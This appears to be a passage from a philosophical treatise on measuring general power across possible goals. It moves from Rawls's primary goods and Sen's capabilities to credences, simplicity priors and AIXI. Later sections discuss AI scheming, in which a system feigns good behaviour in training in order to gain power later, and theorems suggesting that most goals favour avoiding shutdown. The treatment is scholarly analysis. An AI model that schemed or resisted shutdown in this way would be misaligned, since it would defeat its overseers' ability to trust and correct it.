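*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1971) defines *primary goods* as "things that every rational man is presumed to want". Social primary goods, which a society's institutions distribute, are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the bases of self-respect. Health, vigour, intelligence and imagination are natural primary goods, which institutions influence but don't directly control.

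Rawls makes several claims about the usefulness of primary goods that are not equivalent. He writes that they "normally have a use" whatever a person's plan of life, that they are "necessary means" whatever her ends, and that people with more of them can generally expect more success at their ends. For example, water is necessary for any plan, but beyond some point more of it helps nobody. Ranking positions by primary goods requires the last claim, which is the easiest to dispute.

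Rawls's argument for his principles of justice depends on this claim. He asks what people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own place in society, their talents or their *conception of the good*, meaning their view of what makes a life worth living. Each wants to advance her own aims without knowing what they are, so Rawls assumes that everyone prefers more primary goods to fewer, which gives them a way to rank societies. He argues that they would put equal basic liberties first and fair equality of opportunity next, and would then allow economic inequalities only where these do as much as possible for the worst-off, a rule he calls the *difference principle*.

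Rawls concedes that once the veil of ignorance lifts, some people may, "for religious or other reasons", not want more primary goods. He replies with the reasoning behind menu inclusion, that nobody has to accept more than she wants and nobody suffers from a greater liberty.

The goods also have to be combined into a single index, and Rawls reduces the need for weights without removing it. He puts liberties strictly before income, so no amount of money makes up for losing them, but this is itself a very unequal weighting. He assumes that wealth and authority usually go together, so one can normally tell who is worst off without weighting them. He still needs weights for the worst-off group, and he would set them by asking what combination of goods it would be rational for a typical member to prefer. He admits that this relies on intuition.

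Suppose one economy gives a group £18,000 a year each and no say at work, and another gives them £16,000 and a vote on how the workplace is run. Someone saving for a house would probably choose the first, and someone who hates taking orders would choose the second. Someone behind the veil of ignorance doesn't know which of these people she is, so she would have to decide how much each aim counts, a decision the list of goods was meant to make unnecessary.

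### Aims that the list serves badly

In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that primary goods are much more useful for some conceptions of the good than for others. They are more useful to a person who can carry out her plans with her own money and time than to someone who thinks people can live well only in a particular kind of society, such as one whose members work together towards a shared ideal. The second person can't buy such a society. According to the chapter *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Nagel thought that the concept of primary goods itself biases the choice of principles towards individualism.

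Adina Schwartz made a related objection in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973). Her example is a person who learns, after the veil of ignorance lifts, that she is a socialist. She would live better with less wealth, and she objects to living in a society whose members are always trying to get more of it.

Rawls replies that a person who doesn't want more money can turn it down, but this addresses only her own wealth, not the wealth of the people around her. Suppose that in a rich, competitive society she has a 10% chance of the life she values, or 15% if she gives most of her income away. In a poorer society, where neighbours share their work, her chance is 70%. People behind the veil of ignorance who rank societies by expected income would choose the rich one for her. Because she can give money away, a larger income needn't hurt her within one society. But people behind the veil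 are choosing between societies, and neither of these two offers every option the other does.

Arguing that everyone can reasonably bet on wanting more, because few people are socialists of this kind, relies on a distribution over aims, and Rawls wants the people behind his veil to choose without such probabilities.

Schwartz's socialist is a counterexample to the claim that having more is better for everyone, provided that having more includes living in a richer society. Nagel's objection threatens this claim less directly, because even if money helps some people much more than others, more of it is still at least as good for all of them. His objection bears on which goods are on the list and how much they count. An index that includes income but leaves out community will favour any arrangement that gives up community for income.

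### Keeping one's aims open to revision

*Revisability and Rational Choice* (Buchanan 1975) defends Rawls on the ground that people can change their aims. A socialist may one day conclude that she was wrong, and if she has no savings and no right to leave, she will find it hard to act on that conclusion. So she has a reason to value means that her present aims don't require.

Kreps's diner has a similar reason to want both steak and salad on the menu. But her appetite simply changes, while Buchanan is concerned with people who reconsider what is worth pursuing. They need liberty both to reach a well-informed view and to act on it. Buchanan contrasts this with John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty, in which people learn what makes them happy by trying different ways of living. Buchanan's argument doesn't assume that anyone aims at happiness or at her own interests.

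The argument is stronger for freedom of thought than for wealth. Anyone reconsidering her aims benefits from hearing criticism and seeing how other people live, whatever she decides. But how much money she will need depends on what she decides. A banker who becomes a hermit, for example, will need less.

The possibility that the socialist will revise her aims should change her choice of society only if revision is likely enough. Suppose the only other aim she might adopt is a career in business, where her chance of success would be 60% in the rich society and 20% in the poor one. If she thinks she has a 10% chance of changing her mind, her overall chance of success is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 60% = 19.5% in the rich society and 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65% in the poor one. The rich society becomes the better choice only if her chance of changing her mind is above about 58%. The possibility of revision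 gives her a reason to want primary goods, but the strength of that reason depends on how her possible future aims are weighted.

One can avoid these weights by assuming that everyone has an interest in being able to revise their aims, and that this interest takes priority over the aims themselves. A nun who has taken permanent vows might deny having such an interest.

### A list for citizens

Rawls took this route in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He admits that his earlier book left it unclear whether the list of goods rests only on facts about society or also on a conception of the person. He now says it rests on both, and refers readers to Buchanan's article for a fuller discussion.

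On this conception, citizens have two "highest-order interests". One is to develop and use a sense of justice, and the other is to develop and use the ability to choose, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. These interests justify each item on the list.

| Primary good | Why citizens need it |
|---|---|
| Basic liberties, such as freedom of thought | To form and revise a conception of the good, and to develop a sense of justice |
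| Free movement and choice of occupation | To pursue their aims, and to change them |
| Powers that come with positions of responsibility | To use their capacities for self-government |
| Income and wealth | To exchange for whatever serves a wide range of ends |
| Social bases of self-respect | To pursue their aims with confidence |

The two interests in Rawls's conception of the citizen determine both which goods are on the list and how important they are relative to one another, including why liberty comes before income. Rawls says he did not arrive at the list by finding out which means people's actual aims have in common. A survey might find that people share few or no aims.

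Rawls also gives up the idea of serving every aim. He writes that it is neither possible nor desirable to help everyone advance their ends no matter what these are, since some people may want to oppress others. The scheme need only leave room for a "sufficiently wide range of ends", including ways of life fully worthy of human effort. The phrase is close to Bostrom's "wide range of final goals", but Rawls limits his range by a moral view of what citizens may ask of one another.

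This protects the list from Schwartz's example, because Rawls no longer needs to claim that the socialist would be better off with more. But she can still complain that her society serves her aims badly. Rawls argues that citizens are responsible for their aims and can adjust them to the resources they can expect. He compares someone content with milk, bread and beans to someone distraught without expensive wines, and denies that the second person has a claim to extra income. That seems fair for wine but less convincing for the socialist, because she isn't asking for a larger share of anything.

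In *A Theory of Justice?*, Pettit objected that the choice Rawls attributes to people behind the veil reflects the upbringing dominant in Western democracies. He thought the theory useful for putting one sense of justice in order, but not at all universal. Rawls came close to conceding this in his later account, since it assumes that citizens already accept, at least implicitly, the conception of the person it rests on.

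This may matter little for a theory of justice in a democracy, because citizens need some public basis for settling claims against each other, and primary goods are easier to observe than happiness or success. But the later account no longer supports the claim that some goods are useful whatever one wants. We can't predict what a tyrant or a hermit will try to get from a list of what citizens need in order to cooperate fairly. Rawls says the index is not meant to estimate how far individuals succeed in advancing their ends, so it isn't a measure of general power, although people with a larger share of the goods will often have more of it.

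### Turning goods into results

Even if everyone had the same aims, an index of goods could rank people wrongly. Sen (1979) objects in *Equality of What* that people can make different use of the same goods because they differ in health, body size, climate or location. A disabled person may have to spend money just to get about, and the difference principle does not adjust such a person's share for the disability. Sen allows that an index of primary goods might work quite well if people were very similar.

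Suppose Omar uses a wheelchair and has £320 a week, of which he spends £90 on adapted taxis. Ines has £270 and spends £20 on buses to make the same journeys. If they are equal in every other primary good, Omar ranks higher on any index that rises with income. But after travel he has £230 left and Ines has £250, so she can buy everything he can and still have £20 left.

One person can have at least as much of every good on the list as another and still have a smaller menu of options. This difficulty is different from Nagel's, and changing the weights on goals won't solve it.

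Rawls accepts part of the objection in the 1982 essay. He sets special medical needs aside because he thinks a theory of justice should begin with citizens whose capacities are within a normal range, and he suggests that Sen's approach may be an essential complement to his own when the theory is extended. It is doubtful that these cases can safely be postponed, since age, pregnancy and climate also affect what people can do with an income, and most people need more help at some time in their lives.

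Sen's remedy is to compare what people can do and be, instead of what they own. The London Review of Books' *freer than others* explains that he regards primary goods as means rather than ends and wants to judge equality by freedom itself. Comparing people by the lives open to them brings back the problem of ranking two sets of options when neither contains the other.

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, separates which things are valuable from how valuable each of them is. Knowing which things are valuable is enough to rank some pairs of lives by dominance, but comparing the rest requires a view of how much each thing matters. People don't have to agree on exact weights for this, just as they didn't have to in order to call London freer than Albania. Sen generally ranks a pair when all the weightings that people can reasonably defend rank it the same way, and leaves other pairs unranked.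 This is like dominance over an admissible set of goals, with weights in place of goals.

Suppose that three towns have the following scores out of 100, and that people care only about health and schooling.

| Town | Health | Schooling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 90 |

No town is at least as good as another on both counts, so dominance ranks none of the three pairs. If *w* is the weight on health and 1 − *w* the weight on schooling, A beats B when *w* is above 1/3, A beats C when it is above 2/3, and B beats C when it is above 7/9. Suppose the reasonable weights on health run from 0.4 to 0.7. Then A and C both rank above B at every weight in that range, and only the pair A and C remains unranked.

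People have to argue about which weights are reasonable, and Sen leaves this largely to public discussion. If the discussion persuades everyone that health should count for no more than 0.6, C ranks above A and the ranking is complete. If someone instead makes a good case for a weight of 0.3, A and B become unranked as well.

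## Treating the distribution as an observer's uncertainty

In public discussion of the kind Sen describes, people look for weights they can defend to one another. An observer who only wants to know what an agent is likely to do doesn't need weights that others would accept. She can use her own *credences*, or degrees of belief, about what the agent wants as the weights. These need no privileged status, because she doesn't claim that they are the right ones for judging power, and another observer may have different credences.

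Turner and colleagues sometimes treat their distribution over reward functions as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". They say an observer might be unsure because she knows where a system will operate but not exactly how its designers reward it, or because she is thinking about future systems whose details nobody knows yet. They add that their results also hold when the observer knows the goal.

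Thorstad restates their model with credences in place of the distribution, so that a state's power is the value an agent can expect there, given uncertainty about rewards. He usually attributes the credences to the agent, but once to "we". The difference matters because an agent that is unsure of its own goal, like Kreps's diner, has a reason to keep its options open, while an observer's uncertainty gives the agent no such reason. If Omar is certain that he will want salad, a stranger's doubts about his tastes won't make him look for a longer menu.

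### Two observers and one position

Suppose Ines's sister and Omar, who has just met Ines, each wonder whether Ines would do better on Sunday in town or on the coast. Both know what each place offers, including the even chance of wind for sailing, and both assume that Ines wants one of the five outcomes and nothing else.

| What Ines wants | Omar's credence | Her sister's credence | Chance in town | Chance on the coast |
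|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Film | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chess | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Swim | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Sail | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 |

An observer's probability that Ines can get what she wants is the sum of each credence multiplied by the matching chance. For Omar this is 0.6 in town and 0.3 on the coast, and for Ines's sister it is 0.2 in town and 0.55 on the coast. They disagree about which place gives Ines more general power, although they agree on every fact about both places.

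Then Ines tells them that she wants to sail. Both now put all their credence on sailing, so both rate town at 0 and the coast at 0.5. General power is now only the ability to get one particular thing. The same is true in Thorstad's version of the model, where a state's power under known rewards depends only on how well the best policy does by those rewards.

This is odd if "power" describes what Ines could bring about. Neither menu changed when she spoke, yet Omar's figure for town fell from 0.6 to zero. A defender of the epistemic view can reply that the figure was never a property of the town alone. Two people can assign different probabilities to a sealed envelope containing a cheque without disagreeing about the envelope. But then we can't say how much general power Ines has until we specify who is asking and what they know.

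The epistemic view also makes the notion of power less useful. An observer with credences over goals can calculate how likely Ines is to prefer town, which is 0.6 for Omar and 0.2 for her sister. Averaging her success over those goals adds nothing to that prediction, and in the patient agent's choice between north and north-east the average gave the wrong prediction. Credences also don't provide a common unit for comparing success at different goals.

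Some credences are still better than others. If Ines's sister makes many such forecasts, and the things she rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time, she is a better guide than someone whose 80% forecasts come true less often. Observers also can't rank two menus in opposite orders when one contains the other.

### What ignorance licenses

Omar gave the five goals equal credence because he knew nothing about Ines. He was following the *principle of indifference*, under which we give possibilities equal probabilities if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. This is clear when the possibilities form a definite list. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described a case in which they don't.

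An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle. A *chord* is a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is a random chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we pick the two end points at random, we can turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first point. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if it ends on the opposite arc. The probability is 1/3.
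- If we pick the chord's distance from the centre at random, the chord is longer than a side when this distance is less than half the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the chord is longer than a side when the midpoint lies in a smaller circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly, but over a different quantity, and the question doesn't say which quantity to use.

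The same thing happens with goals. Suppose Ines must again choose between the veto and the boost, this time with three offices. The veto leaves two offices with a 1/2 chance each, and the boost gives one office a 3/5 chance and the other two 1/5 each. Three observers who know nothing about her tastes could apply the principle as follows.

| What the observer spreads evenly | Probability that Ines prefers the veto |
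|---|---|
| Which one office she wants, the others being worthless to her | 0 |
| The score of each office, drawn independently between 0 and 1 | 2/3 |
| Which one office she can't accept, the others being equally good | 1 |

The first and last rows follow from comparing 1/2 with 3/5, and 1 with 4/5. For the middle row, if the scores from worst to best are *a*, *b* and *c*, the veto is worth (*b* + *c*)/2 and the boost is worth (*a* + *b* + 3*c*)/5. The veto is therefore better when *b* lies more than a third of the way from *a* to *c*. Since *b* is equally likely to fall anywhere between them, the probability of this is 2/3.

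All three observers treat the offices alike, yet their predictions range from certainty of one choice to certainty of the other. Giving each method equal credence would yield a probability of 5/9, but adding a fourth method could change that figure.

An observer who wants the distribution that assumes least can maximise entropy, but must first choose how to describe the possibilities. Turner and colleagues point out that independent, uniform scores have the maximum entropy, meaning that they leave the most uncertainty. But, as with the film's score and its square, the result depends on the scale. If the observer instead lists three possible favourites, equal credence in each has the maximum entropy.

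Researchers who study AI systems face this choice too. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare two methods: drawing scores across the whole environment, and giving scores to only some states or transitions and almost nothing to the rest. They expect the second method to favour agents that look further ahead. In a loose analogue, they trained copies of a language model with feedback either on every token (a word or part of one) or on a single random token in each text. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of copy apart from their internal activity, and it still could when the copies had trained on a different set of maths problems. This preliminary evidence suggests that the way one draws goals makes a substantive difference.

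Bertrand's question has a definite answer once we know how the chords are produced. The answer is 1/2 if long straws land at random across a circle on the floor, and 1/3 if a spinner picks two points on the rim.

### Weighting goals by their simplicity

Another response to ignorance is to treat simpler goals as more likely. Its advantage over equal weighting is that the weights can sum to one over an infinite list of goals, provided they shrink fast enough as the goals get longer to describe.

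Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use such weights to measure the intelligence of machines, which they understand as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is close to the usual definition of general power, except that it compares agents and not positions. In a slightly simplified form, the score of a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(ν)) · *V*(ν, π)

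The sum runs over all environments ν that a computer could simulate. Each environment includes its own rewards, and so its own goal. *V*(ν, π) is the average reward the policy earns there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(ν) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

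The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. To define length formally, one has to choose a reference machine, a *universal Turing machine* that can run any program. A toy version with Ines's five possible favourites shows why this choice matters.

| Favourite | Bits in language 1 | Weight | Bits in language 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 1/16 |
| Film | 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/16 |
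| Chess | 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 1/8 |
| Swim | 4 | 1/16 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Sail | 4 | 1/16 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the first language, town scores 7/8 and the coast 3/32. In the second, town scores 1/4 and the coast 1/2.

Switching programming languages changes the complexity of any object by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to the other. An extra hundred bits matters little when compressing a large file, but it can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ when complexity appears in the exponent.

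Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of machine can matter. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to maximise expected reward under weights of this kind. By construction, AIXI gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same machine. Leike and Hutter prove that when the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to zero, while other policies score almost 1.

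To do this, they construct an environment that gives an agent a reward of 0 forever if its first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever otherwise. Some reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight. They also prove that every computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score under some machine. Dominance doesn't help either, since they show that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one.

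Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine. This undercuts the earlier claim in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) that AIXI is "completely and essentially uniquely defined", unlike Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of starting probabilities open.

These machines look contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should regard them as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find one by asking how easily machines can simulate each other, and he proved that the weighting he was looking for doesn't exist. We could instead require a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one, but somebody would have to choose the standard, and the requirement may not exclude much. On one of the machines that makes AIXI follow an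 arbitrary policy unless its prospects fall below 1/1000, ordinary programs need only about 10 extra bits.

Simplicity weights can still be good credences when the process that gives an agent its goal tends to produce goals with short descriptions in the observer's language. Much of the argument over the goals of future AI systems is about whether the process that produces them has this tendency.

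### Counting the goals of AI systems

The argument is sharpest over *scheming*, in which an AI system performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates a probability of about 25% that a system will scheme if it pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and was trained with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

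Carlsmith describes, but doesn't endorse, a strict counting argument. To earn high reward in training, a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well now helps it gain the power to pursue that goal later. So there are "more" schemers that earn high reward, and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. He prefers a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be lots of ways for a system to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training avoids it.

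Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They take the case of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of ways to answer all the problems while getting those 992 right has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of these ways get most of the other answers wrong. A count would therefore predict that the network can't add, but networks trained on this problem do learn to add. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like a random draw from everything that fits the data. They blame the principle of indifference, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. (Carlsmith's 25% isn't for quite the same claim, since it assumes a system that already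 pursues goals coherently.)

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, accepts that networks generalise but thinks Belrose and Pope should count programs instead of complete lists of answers. Suppose that every program is 20 bits long and the machine ignores any bits after the instructions end. A rule that takes 8 bits leaves 12 bits free, so 4,096 programs carry it out, while only four programs carry out a rule that takes 18 bits. Counting programs equally thus favours simple rules such as addition. A later commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes the counting argument and the simplicity argument as two forms of the same argument, and adds that a description of a helpful goal is one entry in a very long list of goals.

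This version handles the addition example, but it makes the count depend on the choice of machine, as every simplicity weighting does. Another comment on the essay gives the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000. Almost every guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6, because some guesses are much more probable than others. A defender of counting concedes that "you always need some kind of measure", but maintains that most goals are misaligned under every measure that seems reasonable. This argument is better than a bare count and resembles Sen's use of a range of defensible weights, but it requires a judgment about which measures are reasonable for goals that come from training.

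Carlsmith replied that if a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, and we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it seems sensible to think he probably ate at a Chinese one, even though he didn't pick at random. This seems right, but the number of restaurants is evidence about tastes. Restaurants stay open because people eat in them, so a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants probably has many people who like Chinese food. The number of goals one can describe isn't evidence about training in this way, because training had no part in making the list of goals.

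The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the rest. If an AI system had a separate component that held its goal and drove its behaviour, one could spread credence evenly over goals but not over behaviour, and the addition example would not undermine the counting argument. Belrose and Pope deny that trained networks have such a component. They think that talk of a system's goal only summarises its behaviour. In later comments, Belrose called this "an argument in the alternative", meant for people who still accept some form of indifference.

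The addition example is strong evidence against reasoning from a bare count of possibilities, though it is weaker evidence that scheming is improbable. We can test whether a network has learned to add by giving it new problems. But a capable schemer would behave in training just as a well-meaning system would, so we can't distinguish the two by their success on new problems of the same kind. The 25% and 0.1% figures are both judgements about what training tends to produce, and neither follows from counting.

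### How the agent came by its goal

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of these arguments. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, then, absent any strong reason to expect Ys, we are much more likely to get an X. The argument depends mostly on whether we are drawing from that space and whether we have a strong reason to expect Ys. An observer can't assess either without knowing how the agent came to have its goal.

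Thorstad makes a similar point about permutations. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two scores gives a goal that favours robbery. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to arrange the four scores, and 18 of them rank a crime highest. None of this makes it likelier that he would have become a criminal. His values came from his genes, upbringing and capacity for moral learning, not from shuffling scores among outcomes. He concludes that we can learn little about a particular agent from facts about most value functions unless we add assumptions about how it learns and the environment in which it trained.

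The objection doesn't apply to every use of equal credences. If a designer picks a robot's goal by rolling a die, an observer who knows this should give the six possible goals equal credence. If the designer picks the goal that customers will pay most for, the observer needs to know something about the customers. And if the robot learns its goal from experience, the observer needs to know what its makers rewarded and which goals would have earned the same reward.

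Watching the agent helps an observer learn its goal only if its possible goals would lead to different behaviour. Suppose she thinks one goal is ten times as likely as another, but an agent with either goal would pass every test in training. After a hundred passes, she should still think the first goal is ten times as likely. To revise that estimate, she needs a test on which agents with the two goals would behave differently, or evidence from similar agents about which goal this kind of training usually produces.

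## How outcomes are divided up

Even an observer who knew exactly how an agent got its goal would need a list of outcomes to score by that goal, and the list could be more or less detailed. The approaches to general power really differ in how this level of detail affects their rankings of positions. Some give the same ranking at any level of detail, while others can give opposite rankings when only the description of the outcomes changes.

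### Counting buses

Suppose one village has a train and a blue bus, and another has a blue bus, a red bus and a green bus, all going to the same town at the same times. The second village offers more options if we count vehicles (three against two), but the first offers more if we count kinds of vehicle (two against one).

Pattanaik and Xu used a similar example against their own theorem, which derives from three axioms the rule that freedom is measured by counting options. As van Hees recounts in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004), the axioms imply that a train alone offers as much freedom as a blue car alone, and that the two remain equal when a red car is added to each. A train and a red car then offer no more freedom than a blue car and a red car. Pattanaik and Xu found this so implausible that they regarded the theorem as a sort of impossibility result and suggested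 giving up the independence axiom.

Van Hees tries a weaker axiom instead. If two menus offer equal freedom, adding the same option to both keeps them equal only if that option is equally different from each menu. He shows that counting satisfies this axiom only when all pairs of options are equally different. Someone who counts vehicles and accepts the axiom must therefore say that a red bus differs from a blue bus as much as a train does.

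Applying equal weights afresh to each new list of outcomes makes the weights on goals depend on how the list divides the outcomes. If the outcomes are going by train, going by bus and walking, and each is the only outcome that satisfies a third of the goals, buses get a weight of 1/3. If the list separates three colours of bus, it has five outcomes with 1/5 each, and buses get 3/5. Someone who had settled on 1/3 for buses beforehand would give each colour 1/9, so the total for buses would stay the same.

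### Which rankings survive a finer list

Approaches that start from a weighting over goals can handle the buses. If all buses score the same under every goal on the list, the best score from a menu is the same with one bus or three. This holds for Kreps's diner, who weights her own possible tastes, and for an observer who weights goals by her credences. If a few people care about colour, their goals go on the list with a small weight.

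Inclusion is less stable. A more detailed description can leave a ranked pair unranked, but it can't reverse their order. If one menu contains everything on another under a detailed description, it also does under a coarser one, but the converse can fail. For example, one village might have a train and a red bus, and another only a blue bus. The first has everything the second has if we ignore color, but neither village's menu includes the other's if we distinguish red buses from blue ones.

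Counting permutations of goals offers no such protection. When Ines chose between a stall with cherries and a stall with apples and bananas, her favourite fruit was at the second stall in four of the six rearrangements of the scores. If the first stall has three varieties of cherry and the list separates them, there are five outcomes and 120 rearrangements, and the cherry stall has the favourite in 72. Empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes when each can be reached with certainty, so its ranking of the stalls reverses too. Weights on issues and lists of primary goods have the same problem if someone splits an issue or a liberty into several items and gives each the full weight of the original.

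Extra detail increases the number of options only when the agent can choose between the new outcomes. If chance decides the colour of the bus, the traveller still has one way of taking a bus, but it is now a lottery over three outcomes. Relabelling outcomes can't turn a train journey, whose outcome is certain, into such a lottery, so the permutation theorems no longer apply to the choice between them. The same thing happens in Pac-Man if a ghost moves at random. Dying always leads to the same final state, but every plan for staying alive leads to a lottery, because the final state includes the ghosts' positions. The theorem that most goals favour staying alive then doesn't apply, although the player still has far more options if she survives.

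### Dreamland

Thorstad uses extra states to challenge the argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. He takes the eight-state world of Turner and colleagues, where an agent can shut down or enter a room on the left or right, and replaces the shutdown state with a network called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

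If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Three states are enough if the agent can stay in each of them. The theorem that implied most goals favour the rooms over shutdown now implies that most favour Dreamland over the rooms, at every discount rate. The majority can be very large. For example, a patient agent might want to spend its time in one particular state. The original world has eight such goals, of which one favours shutdown, four favour a room, and three concern states that the agent only passes through. If Dreamland has 100 states, there are 107 such goals, and 100 of them favour Dreamland.

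Thorstad argues that this presents Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, but then the danger they describe would be easy to remove, since we would only have to tell artificial agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad is somewhat sympathetic to this reply, but he thinks it abandons the kind of argument that made shutdown look unlikely. If the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, it is hard to see why it should matter that shutdown is only one state.

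The second reply is easier to accept than he suggests. A defender can hold that the states of Dreamland differ in ways that hardly any agent cares about, while the things an agent could do in the rooms differ in ways that many agents care about. That position is consistent, and probably true of most goals that people would think of giving a machine. But it relies on a judgement about what agents care about, and the theorem was supposed to hold without one.

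### A log of past actions

Recording more about what has already happened can change the verdict, even if nothing new is built. Suppose a robot presses button A or button B at each of three steps. Pressing A at the first step shuts the robot down, and its later presses have no effect. If it presses B first, each later press of A turns a lamp on and each later press of B turns the lamp off. The table gives three definitions of an outcome. For goals that give no two outcomes the same score, the last column shows the share of each orbit for which the robot does best to keep running.

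| What counts as one outcome | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes if it keeps running | Share favouring running |
|---|---|---|---|
| How things stand at the end | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| What the lamp did at each step | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Which buttons the robot pressed | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

With fifty steps instead of three, the first and last shares stay the same, but the middle share rises so much that shutdown is best for only about one goal in 560 trillion. All three rows describe the same robot and lamp.

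In an online debate with Turner in 2021, a critic generalized the last row to any environment by adding to each state a log of every action so far. The log affects nothing else. Different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state, so the states form a branching tree. If the same number of actions is always available, the tree looks the same from every state. If the states' scores are also independent draws from one distribution, every state has the same POWER, including those in which the robot is shut down.

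Turner agreed that instrumental convergence disappears for most goals over the enlarged states, because such goals can make any behaviour optimal. For any sequence of presses, a goal can score 1 if the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise. If we drew a score at random for each complete history of actions and observations, the best behaviour would look like random twitching. But he pointed out that the enlarged model still includes the original goals, as goals that ignore the log. An even distribution over goals defined on the original states becomes a distribution over these, and an agent with one of them avoids shutdown exactly as before.

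He also thought the log was unnatural because it keeps recording a robot's choices after the robot has been destroyed, which a security camera could not do. The critic replied that the robot could instead be shut in a sealed box, where it could still make choices but not affect anything outside. He added that in a deterministic world with reversible laws, one can usually work out every past action from the present state, so the world already contains a log. He found it absurd that a tiny record somewhere in a large world should determine whether instrumental convergence holds there.

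Both of them have a point. The log doesn't change what any particular agent will do, so it can't matter in itself. But if the model's states include the log, a rule that spreads weight evenly over those states gives nearly all the weight to goals that are partly about the log. Turner's results about states therefore depend on first restricting goals to those that depend only on how things are, not on how they came about. This excludes many ordinary goals, such as winning a race without cheating or keeping a promise, because they depend on the history.

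Inclusion ranks even fewer positions against each other if an outcome includes every choice that led to it. Being posted to the third office after declining to use a veto is then a different outcome from being posted there by a plain draw. Someone with a veto can no longer imitate the plain draw by ignoring the veto, because a goal might penalise having had one. The menus that follow two different choices have nothing in common, so neither can contain the other. Inclusion therefore ranks a position only against the later positions that the agent could reach from it by her own choices.

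Even the most cautious ranking needs a decision about which differences to leave out. The usual decision, that an unused veto makes no difference to the outcome, is sensible for nearly everyone but still excludes some goals.

### Physical units of action

One proposed remedy is to divide up outcomes physically, as Steiner and Carter do when they count actions by the space and time they take up. Three buses of different colours that leave together on the same route take a passenger through practically the same places at the same times, so the choice of colour adds almost nothing to the count.

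Measuring area instead of counting rooms removes some of the arbitrariness. Suppose a robot can open a door to ten storerooms of 4 square metres each, or a door to a kitchen and a bathroom that total 18 square metres. If a builder takes out the partitions between the storerooms, their number falls from ten to one, but the area behind the door is still 40 square metres. Measuring in square feet wouldn't change the ratio between the two areas either.

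The size of the unit can matter again when we count combinations of acts, as Carter does to explain why threats reduce freedom. Suppose Omar can use half the house all day, while Ines can use all of it in the morning but must sit in one chair in the afternoon. If we divide the house into *n* equal parts and count the ways to pair a morning part with an afternoon part, Omar has (*n*/2)² combinations and Ines has *n*. With two parts, Omar has 1 and Ines has 2. With four parts, each has 4, and with eight, Omar has 16 and Ines has 8. A defender can answer that we should make the parts very small, and in this example Omar then has more combinations.

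Dividing outcomes into smaller physical units still weights goals by their physical extent, so moving a pen to sign a treaty counts for hardly anything. This weighting is more stable than one based on our vocabulary, but it needs justification as much as any other.

### Weights for similarity

Another remedy is to keep the detailed list but discount options that resemble each other. In later work, Pattanaik and Xu sort a menu into groups of similar options and count the fewest groups needed to cover it. The three buses then form one group. Van Hees objects that similarity comes in degrees. This method treats a blue train and a red bus as offering as much freedom as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

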